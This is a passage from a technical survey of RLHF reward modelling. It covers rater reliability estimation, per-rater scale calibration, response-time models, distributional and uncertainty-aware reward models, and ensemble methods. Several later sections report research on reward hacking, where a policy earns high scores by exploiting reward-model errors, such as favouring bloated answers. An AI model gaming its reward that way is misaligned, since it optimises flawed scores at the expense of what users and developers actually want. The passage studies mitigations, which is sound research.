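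The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to this method, because the language model supplies the normative assumption when it labels some choices as mistakes. Such labels are reasonable for the Linda question, which has a correct answer, but much less so for a rater's preference for long answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Their method also discards most of the information in a biased choice, whereas a model of the bias could use it.

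### Engagement that contradicts a user's interests

People also make systematic errors when they use a product, and those who notice their errors may try to correct for them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with something but impulsively for how long. For example, someone wants calm music while working but can't stop listening to a favourite singer once a song starts. A service that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer.

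The user can refuse the singer's songs to influence later recommendations, but this means giving up some enjoyment now. Let a be the reward from the tempting item and b the larger reward from the better one. Always accepting gives a at every step. Refusing gives nothing at first and b from then on, so it pays only if the user's discount on the future, γ, is greater than a/b. In terms of how far ahead the user effectively looks, this means

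$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{b}{b-a}$$

If b is 10, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead when a is 8, and more than 20 when a is 9.5. Users who don't look that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, so the service never learns that they would prefer something else. This condition applies when users who really want the tempting item are common enough to dominate the service's recommendations.

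A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose the tempting item holds attention twice as long as the better one, their rewards are 8 and 10, and pressing the button reduces the user's reward by 1. With the button, the user needs to look only 3.5 steps ahead instead of 5. Users can also communicate what they want separately from what they consume, so they can still accept the tempting item some of the time.

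A reward model trained on this behaviour would also need to account for strategy. A user may refuse a song they enjoy because they don't want the service to recommend more like it. Shirali's analysis is purely theoretical, and assumes that users know their own rewards and that the service knows the users' strategies. Real users may not realise that their refusals have any effect.

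## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Ghosal and colleagues fitted a rationality parameter, β, to each type of feedback. People also differ in how carefully they judge, so the choice rule can have a separate β for each rater j:

$$P(A\succ B\mid j)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

The model therefore gives more weight to the choices of careful raters. Suppose reward gaps of +1 and −1 are equally likely at first. A choice of A multiplies the odds of +1 by 7.4 if the rater is careful (β = 2) and by 1.6 if the rater is careless (β = 0.5). If one careful rater picks A and three careless ones pick B, the odds still favour A by 1.6 to 1.

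Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per rater may be too simple, because the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each rater a separate β for each type of context, so a nurse can have a high β for medical questions and a low one for computer code. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead makes β a function of contextual information, which can include the rater's background. Training alternates between improving the reward and improving this function, holding the other fixed each time.

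### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Developers hire raters because they don't already know which response is better, so they can't measure reliability by marking the raters' answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), which estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together. RGPO builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

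RGPO assumes that each comparison i has a hidden true label t: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each rater j has a table of probabilities C, where C with subscripts t and k is the chance that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. This table can describe habits that β can't, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. The method repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

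1. Use the current tables to calculate the probability γ of each true label. Here π is how common the label is overall and y is the label that rater j gave:

$$\gamma_{it}\;\propto\;\pi_t\prod_{j}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

2. Use these probabilities to update π and each rater's table, summing over the comparisons that the rater judged:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}}$$

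For example, suppose there are no ties and both labels are equally common. One rater is right 90% of the time and picks A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and pick B. The odds that A is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so A is the more probable label even though most raters picked B. In the second step, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two for 0.2 each.

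RGPO trains on the most probable labels and drops the comparisons it classifies as ties. It gives each remaining comparison a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is higher when reliable raters agree.

Huang and colleagues tested this on language models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the share of answers that beat GPT-4's from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length. Arena-Hard scores improved in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and training method, and fell slightly in the other two.

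Some of this gain may come from training on fewer doubtful comparisons. RGPO classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, while an unweighted vote classified 12% as ties. Removing only the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, about half of the full improvement. It raised the AlpacaEval score only to 36.1%, so the estimated labels evidently helped as well.

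The reliability scores themselves are less trustworthy. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers treated all judgements in the same list position as coming from one rater.

Estimating a separate β for each topic would need even more data. MultiPref has 227 raters and four judgements for each of 10,461 pairs, or about 184 judgements per rater. Divided evenly among ten topics, that is about 18 per topic. Even if every reward gap were known to be 1, an estimate from 18 comparisons would have a standard error of about 0.5 for a rater whose true β is 1.

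### When a minority taste looks like carelessness

RGPO assumes that every comparison has one true label. Huang and colleagues describe this label as a statistical summary of diverse judgements, not an objectively correct answer, but the method still scores raters by how well their judgements match it.

In the earlier group, 60% of raters prefer short answers by a gap of 2 and 40% prefer long ones by the same gap. If the estimated labels follow the majority, minority raters match them only 11.9% of the time. The model then treats a minority rater's vote for the long answer as evidence for the short one, multiplying the odds that the short one is better by 7.4. If three majority raters pick the short answer and two minority raters pick the long one, the model is more than 99.99% confident that the short answer is better.

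A real minority usually disagrees with the majority about only some things, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose length decides 30% of comparisons, and everyone picks the better response 88.1% of the time on the rest. A rater with the minority preference about length then matches the estimated labels 65% of the time overall, and gets the same reliability score as a careless rater who picks the majority's answer 65% of the time on every kind of question.

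A developer can tell these two raters apart by having them judge the same comparisons twice. The minority rater changes their answer 21% of the time and the careless one 45%. A developer who wants to keep minority tastes should therefore measure reliability by how often raters agree with themselves, not with the group.

Huang and colleagues' results can't show how much this matters in practice. Both of their benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so a system could score well on them while ignoring the minority's tastes.

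### Choosing whom to ask

Once a system has an estimate of each rater's β, it can use it to decide who should judge the next comparison. The usual statistical measure of how much a choice reveals about the reward gap Δ is

$$I=\beta_j^2\;p\,(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(\beta_j\,\Delta)$$

| Rater | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| β = 2 | 1.000 | 0.420 | 0.001 |

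The best rater to ask depends on how far apart the responses are in quality. The careful rater is much more informative when they are close. When the gap is 4, the careful rater's choice is almost certain in advance and reveals very little, while the careless rater makes enough mistakes to provide some information about the size of the gap.

*Dual Active Learning* chooses the comparison and the rater together. It uses a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the total information matrix for the reward's parameters. This favours comparisons about the parameters with the least information so far. Suppose there are 10 units of information about brevity and 1 about warmth, with no overlap. One more unit about brevity raises the determinant by 10%, while one more about warmth doubles it.

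This can make the minority problem worse. If β mostly measures agreement with the majority, the system will usually avoid asking minority raters about close comparisons, and the new data will make people seem to agree more than they do.

### Correcting how each rater uses the scale

Some raters differ only in how they use numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give poor answers 40 and good ones 60, while another gives them 10 and 90. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it converts the shared reward r into a prediction of each rater's score:

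$$\text{score}_j = m_j\,r + c_j + \text{noise}$$

The slope m is how many points the rater gives for each unit of reward, and the offset c is how generous they are in general. PEBS first fits a line to each rater's own scores. A line based on a few scores could be far off by chance, so PEBS then moves its slope and offset towards the average for all raters. If θ stands for either one,

$$\hat\theta_j=\omega_j\,\theta_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\theta^{\text{average}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

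where τ² is how much the true values vary between raters and V is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. V falls as the rater supplies more scores. Suppose τ² is 1 and each rating has a noise variance of 4. With four ratings, V is 4/4 = 1 and the weight ω is 0.5. With 36 ratings, V is 4/36 and the weight is 0.9. If a rater's own scores suggest an offset 2 points above average, PEBS uses 1 point after four ratings and 1.8 points after 36.

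Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, using scores that were held out from the fitting:

| Calibration | Root mean squared error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

Pairwise accuracy was 0.6834 both with one line for everyone and with PEBS. A line with a positive slope can't change pairwise accuracy, because multiplying two scores by the same positive number and adding the same offset keeps them in the same order. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

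Better calibration can still help when the size of a score matters, for example in the Bradley–Terry loss. PEBS reduced this loss by 5.7% on held-out pairs, although the loss on the typical pair barely changed and a minority of raters accounted for most of the reduction.

Most of the reduction in error came from knowing how generous each rater was. Correcting only this offset reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. The offset correction still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the responses.

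PEBS needs at least five ratings from a person to predict better than a single line fitted to everyone, and does worse with about three. Fitting a separate line to each person without shrinkage needs 20. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It moves the lines of people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which hurts those who really do use the scale unusually. Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when a decision depends on them.

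### Can traits predict who is inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency by comparing the scores each person gave to similar prompts, which they found using embeddings. Scores differed by at least 15 points for 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The 15-point threshold was roughly one standard deviation of how much a person's scores shifted.

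The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because more than half of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. Among the pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering made the group's standard stricter. This difference may arise partly because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering may also remove the sincere views of some lenient raters.

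Developers can't easily predict a rater's inconsistency from what they already know about the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation, though they can't rule out small effects. Raj found something similar for how raters use the scale. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant link to raters' offsets after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

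A model that infers β from demographics should therefore give almost everyone a similar β. If it finds large differences between groups, a likely explanation is that it is treating some groups' different tastes as errors. Relevant expertise is a more plausible predictor, since someone with medical training presumably makes fewer mistakes about medical answers. A developer would still need to check this by asking raters the same questions more than once.

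Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that researchers who add noise parameters still need to ask what kind of inconsistency is present. They classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 25, such as replies to "Hello", they judged that the person probably had no preference to report. In 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, as with a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. A low β would reduce the weight of both kinds, even though only the second contains any information about what the person values.

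### Response time as a measure of strength

Choices alone reveal little about the size of a large reward gap, because people pick the better response almost every time. How long they take may reveal more. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, treats a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence:

$$E(t)=v\,t+B(t)$$

Here v is the reward gap between A and B, and B(t) is a random walk that starts at 0. The person picks A if the evidence reaches +a first and B if it reaches −a first. The boundary a represents caution, since a higher one requires more evidence. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

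$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with β = 2a, so more cautious people are slower and more reliable. The table sets a to 1 and uses the model's own units of time:

| Reward gap | Picks the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

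A larger gap pushes the evidence to the boundary sooner, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the average time almost halves. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but polynomially if response times are used too.

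Response times can also help when raters disagree. In the divided group, when the minority's gap doubled to 4, the pooled choices still favoured the short answer, although the average gap favoured the long one. The stronger preference could hardly make the minority pick the long answer more often, but it can make them pick it faster. With a = 0.5, which matches the usual β of 1, they take 37% less time on average than the majority.

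Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this is enough to recover the average gap, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their method gives each choice a positive or negative sign, depending on which response the rater picked, and multiplies it by a weight that is largest for the quickest choices. The expected result for a rater with gap v is exactly v, so averaging over all raters gives the average gap, whatever the mix of tastes. The method estimates a from the shortest response times.

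In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of Bradley–Terry estimates stopped falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each estimate with the average preference of the 98 participants using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Bradley–Terry already scored about 0.994, which left little room for improvement, and the new method scored about 0.998.

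The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which is equivalent to everyone having the same β. If caution varies, the estimate of a approaches the boundary of the least cautious rater. The method can therefore handle raters with different tastes, but only if they are about equally reliable. If caution differs between known groups, such as people doing different tasks, a developer can estimate a separate boundary for each group.

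Reading time is a bigger obstacle for language models. At 250 words a minute, two 500-word stories take four minutes to read, while the decision may take a few seconds. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to allow for a fixed delay before the decision, but reading time varies with the text and the reader. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of about this length, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. One unusually fast rater was a professional reader who kept a steady pace, so the speed probably didn't reflect strong preferences or carelessness.

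Tracking raters closely may not solve this. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow what raters read before choosing. Some reread much more than others, and raters didn't reread more when the two responses were similar in meaning. Distractions also add error, because if a rater stops to answer the phone, the choice appears to have been very difficult.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces these problems by comparing response times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so a long interruption counts no more than any other slow response. It trains the reward model to put a larger reward gap between two texts when the rater chose between them faster. On simulated data, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% as many comparisons.

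Using response times didn't work on real judgements from MultiPref. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, Bradley–Terry scored 78.4%, the version with response times scored 74.0%, and a version that ranked choices in random order scored 76.3%. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were misleading because they included extra work, such as explaining each choice. Ranking comparisons by how much raters agreed scored higher, at 80.0%. But raters may disagree because their preferences are weak or because they have strong, opposing preferences, and the level of agreement doesn't show which.

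## Representing the reward model's own uncertainty

Suppose a reward model predicts that people will choose one answer over another 50% of the time. People may be indifferent between the two answers, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. The model may also have had too little training data to predict their choices accurately.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the feedback that more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. To separate them, we need a range of plausible models θ that all fit the data, and not just the one that fits best. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard formula. If Y is the answer to a comparison and H is entropy, then

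$$H(Y)=I(Y;\theta)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big]$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains on average even if we know which model is right, so it is aleatoric. The term I(Y; θ) measures how much the plausible models disagree, so it is epistemic. In bits, a fair coin has an entropy of 1:

| What lies behind the 50% | What plausible models predict | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Sensible response |
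|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | All predict 50% | 0 | 1 | Use either answer |
| Half of raters have a gap of +2, half −2 | All predict 50% | 0 | 1 | Personalise, or ask the user |
| Everyone has the same gap, but it could be +2 or −2 | Half predict 88.1%, half 11.9% | 0.47 | 0.53 | Collect more comparisons |

The formula shows when data is lacking but can't distinguish an indifferent group from a divided one. The divided group's uncertainty is aleatoric only because the model has no information about the user. If the model takes the user as an input, the uncertainty is about which half of the group a new user belongs to, and the user's answer to this comparison gives 0.47 bits of information about that.

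### How pooling hides a conflict

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

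Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the reward model can give any response any score. We can see why by setting the derivative of the loss for A's score to zero:

$$\sum_B \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\sum_B P(A\succ B)$$

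The right side adds up A's share of the vote against each response, counting A as tied with itself. The left side increases with r(A), so a response with a larger total gets a higher score.

This means that a third response can change the order of the other two. Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a long answer second and a misspelt long answer last. The other 40% rank the long answer first, the misspelt one second and the short one last. If nobody makes mistakes, the results are:

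| Response | Against short | Against long | Against misspelt | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Misspelt long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretend to prefer the misspelt answer to the correct long one, the long answer's count falls to 40% and the short answer comes first.

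Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank responses by their average reward using only anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Doing so requires more information, such as response times.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a range of possible rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when a rater prefers A to B is

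$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent two opposed groups as two separate peaks.

Comparisons can reveal the spread of a response's reward distribution because a divisive response sometimes beats excellent responses and sometimes loses to poor ones, a pattern that a narrow distribution can't fit. However, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so the spread is meaningful only relative to that of other responses. The loss also treats the rewards of the two responses being compared as independent, although someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another.

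Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The model wasn't given the criterion the rater had used. In the mean-and-variance version, the response explained 0.89 of the variation in reward with only the helpfulness data and 0.77 with only the harmlessness data, but 0.53 with both. The drop showed that something was missing but not what, since careless raters would also reduce this share.

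The distribution can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules. A standard reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. DPL with fixed reward levels did so 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% when each response was scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution. With this scoring, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

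DPL doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty, so it may predict a narrow but wrong distribution for a response unlike anything in its training data.

### Estimating what the model doesn't know

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble. A developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, then uses the mean of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. To save compute, the models can share one frozen language model and differ only in a small network on top. *RewardUQ* uses 20 of these small networks and adds a penalty that keeps each one near its random starting point, so that they don't all become the same.

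Disagreement within an ensemble can reflect disagreement among people rather than a lack of knowledge. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes ensembles in which the weighted share of members that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer short answers, members with 60% of the total weight should score short answers higher, however much data there is.

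A Bayesian final layer needs only one network. It scores a response as a weighted sum of the network's features and estimates how precisely the data determine each weight. Let d be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. The uncertainty about a new difference d* is

$$u=\sqrt{d_*^\top H^{-1}d_*},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

where λ sets how strongly the prior keeps the weights near zero. Suppose λ is 1, and the data contain 99 comparisons of responses that differ by 1 in brevity and three of responses that differ by 1 in warmth. H is then 100 for brevity and 4 for warmth, which gives uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5 about their weights.

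*RewardUQ* uses this version because it is fast to update. It leaves out a factor of p(1 − p) for each comparison, where p is the predicted probability. This factor is at most 1/4, so omitting it treats comparisons as at least four times as informative as they are. The resulting estimates are therefore better for ranking responses by uncertainty than for estimating the size of an error.

Quantile methods learn from numerical ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would get. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for predicting one point too low and 0.1 for predicting one point too high, so the average penalty is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The paper then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to adjust the width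 of the predicted intervals until they contain the true rating about 90% of the time.

This guarantee applies to responses like those in the held-out data, but a policy produces different responses as it trains. The quantiles also describe how ratings vary, so a wide interval may mean that raters disagree about a response, even if the model has seen many similar ones.

### Why uncertainty belongs to differences

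Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so each member of an ensemble can have a different zero point. Suppose one member gives a short answer 3 and a long answer 2, while another gives them 13 and 12. The standard deviation of each answer's score across the two members is 7.1, even though both members score the short answer 1 higher than the long one.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt, which makes the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores meaningless. Adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two responses' rewards fixes this by pulling each pair's average score towards zero.

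Even with a common zero point, the uncertainty about the difference between two scores can be much smaller than the uncertainty about either score. Suppose two answers both have a warmth of 2 and differ by 1 in brevity. In the Bayesian example, the uncertainty about each answer's score is about 1.0, almost all of it from warmth. The uncertainty from warmth cancels when we subtract one score from the other, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.1. *RewardUQ* instead combines the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest plausible score for the other. This can make the model seem uncertain about a comparison it can predict well.

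### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ* tests four estimators: small networks on a shared language model, an ensemble that adapts every layer, a Bayesian final layer, and dropout, which runs one model repeatedly with random parts switched off. It counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

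$$\frac{\text{confident and correct}}{\text{correct}+0.2\times\text{wrong}}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong}+0.2\times\text{correct}}$$

If a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of its correct answers and 20 of its mistakes, it scores 0.476 − 0.056 = 0.42. *RewardUQ* also measures calibration, how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

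The researchers trained models on three preference datasets, with 62,000 to 273,000 examples, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, a step most earlier studies skipped. Larger models brought diminishing gains, partly because they were more often confident when wrong. Calibration was similar across methods, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was typically within 10 percentage points.

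*RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness lies in the labels. In the earlier group, where 60% prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model with this assumption becomes increasingly certain of the pooled gap of 0.31, which matches no rater's own gap. Calibration tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model still predicts the group's overall choice rate correctly. The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether a higher score leads to better behaviour.

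### Using uncertainty for caution

A policy searches for responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a bound on this effect. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and errors vary from response to response with variance v and no heavier tails than a normal distribution, then the expected overestimate is at most

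$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any error that is the same for every response. With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for 10 responses and 3.7 for 1,000.

A cautious system subtracts some multiple of the uncertainty from each response's mean reward. Suppose two answers have these rewards, measured from the same zero point:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
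| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Subtracting one standard deviation reverses the order. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, A still has a 65% chance of being the better answer. By choosing the other answer, the system gives up 0.4 of expected reward to reduce the risk of a bad outcome. This makes sense if A could cause serious harm, but probably not if the worst outcome is a slightly dull recipe.

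The effect of subtracting uncertainty from the reward also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Subtracting epistemic uncertainty steers a policy away from unfamiliar responses, while subtracting aleatoric uncertainty steers it away from responses that people disagree about. The latter helped against jailbreaks, but when people simply have different tastes, it favours a bland answer over one that suits half of them very well.

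Most of the benefit of an ensemble may come from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the average helped slightly with some smaller models, but the plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

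### Choosing what to ask

A system can choose its next comparison in the same way as it chooses a feedback type, by asking the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. This expected-information rule picks the comparison x with the largest epistemic term:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\Big(H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(x)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here p is the probability that a plausible model gives to one of the two answers. Suppose there are two equally plausible models and three possible questions:

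| One model predicts | The other predicts | Average prediction | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 70% | 84% | 0.12 bits |

A simpler rule is to ask about pairs with nearly equal rewards. That rule would select the question on which both models predict 50%, although the answer can't help decide between the models.

The expected-information rule works only if the estimated uncertainty is related to the model's errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which questions chosen by an ensemble of language reward models did no better than random ones, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. *RewardUQ* cites several later studies that used uncertainty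 to learn from fewer labels.

### Training with uncertain rewards

Pan and colleagues apply their intervals to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a useful answer 8 and a bloated one 20, and the group's average is 9. Standard GRPO therefore makes the useful answer slightly less likely and the bloated one much more likely.

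Their method gives less weight to responses with wide intervals:

$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{S^2}{S^2+N_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{S}$$

where S² is the estimated variance of real quality in the group and N² is the noise variance implied by the response's interval. If S² is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps a weight of 0.8 and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps only 0.1. The formula also reduces the penalty for a bad response if its interval is wide.

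The experiments measured how well the model predicted ratings for the half of responses it was most confident about. It explained 0.794 of the variation in ratings on UltraFeedback, against 0.770 for the best alternative. The gains were also small on HelpSteer (0.543 against 0.527) and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF (0.985 against 0.955). The paper's abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. However, these results don't include trained policies, so they don't support that claim.

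Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, did train policies. Their reward is a weighted sum of features in which neither the features nor the weights can be negative, and a prior pushes most of them towards zero. Each response has a distribution over its features, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the shared weights have a distribution that represents epistemic uncertainty. Pairwise accuracy improved, especially with less data:

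| Starting model and training data | Test | Bradley–Terry | Ensemble | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 examples | Held-out data | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 examples | RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 examples | Held-out data | 76.6% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 examples | RewardBench | 77.5% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

The new model also relied less on length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on a test in which the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted.

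Duan and colleagues then used a larger version to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of judgements and the original model's in 31%, and the rest were ties. Across eight standard benchmarks, the trained model averaged 75.0%. The paper gives the original model's average as 62.8%, but the scores it lists for that model average 67.5%, so the gain was about 7.5 points instead of 12. About two thirds of that gain came from one trivia test. These results don't show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed, because the prior that removes most features could have produced the improvement alone.

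*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the influence of rewards when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. The annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that large errors in the reward occur only where the measured uncertainty is large, which is often untrue when ensembles are used to measure it.

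### When every member makes the same mistake

If every member of an ensemble overrates long answers by the same amount, they don't disagree, and averaging leaves the error unchanged. Afrin and Shihab show how this affects an ensemble of J members. If each has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{error variance of the average}=\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}$$

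For five members:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble's estimated uncertainty is therefore lowest when its average score is least reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the members' scores alone. If every member scores a response 1 point too high, the scores match those an accurate ensemble would give a response that is 1 point better.

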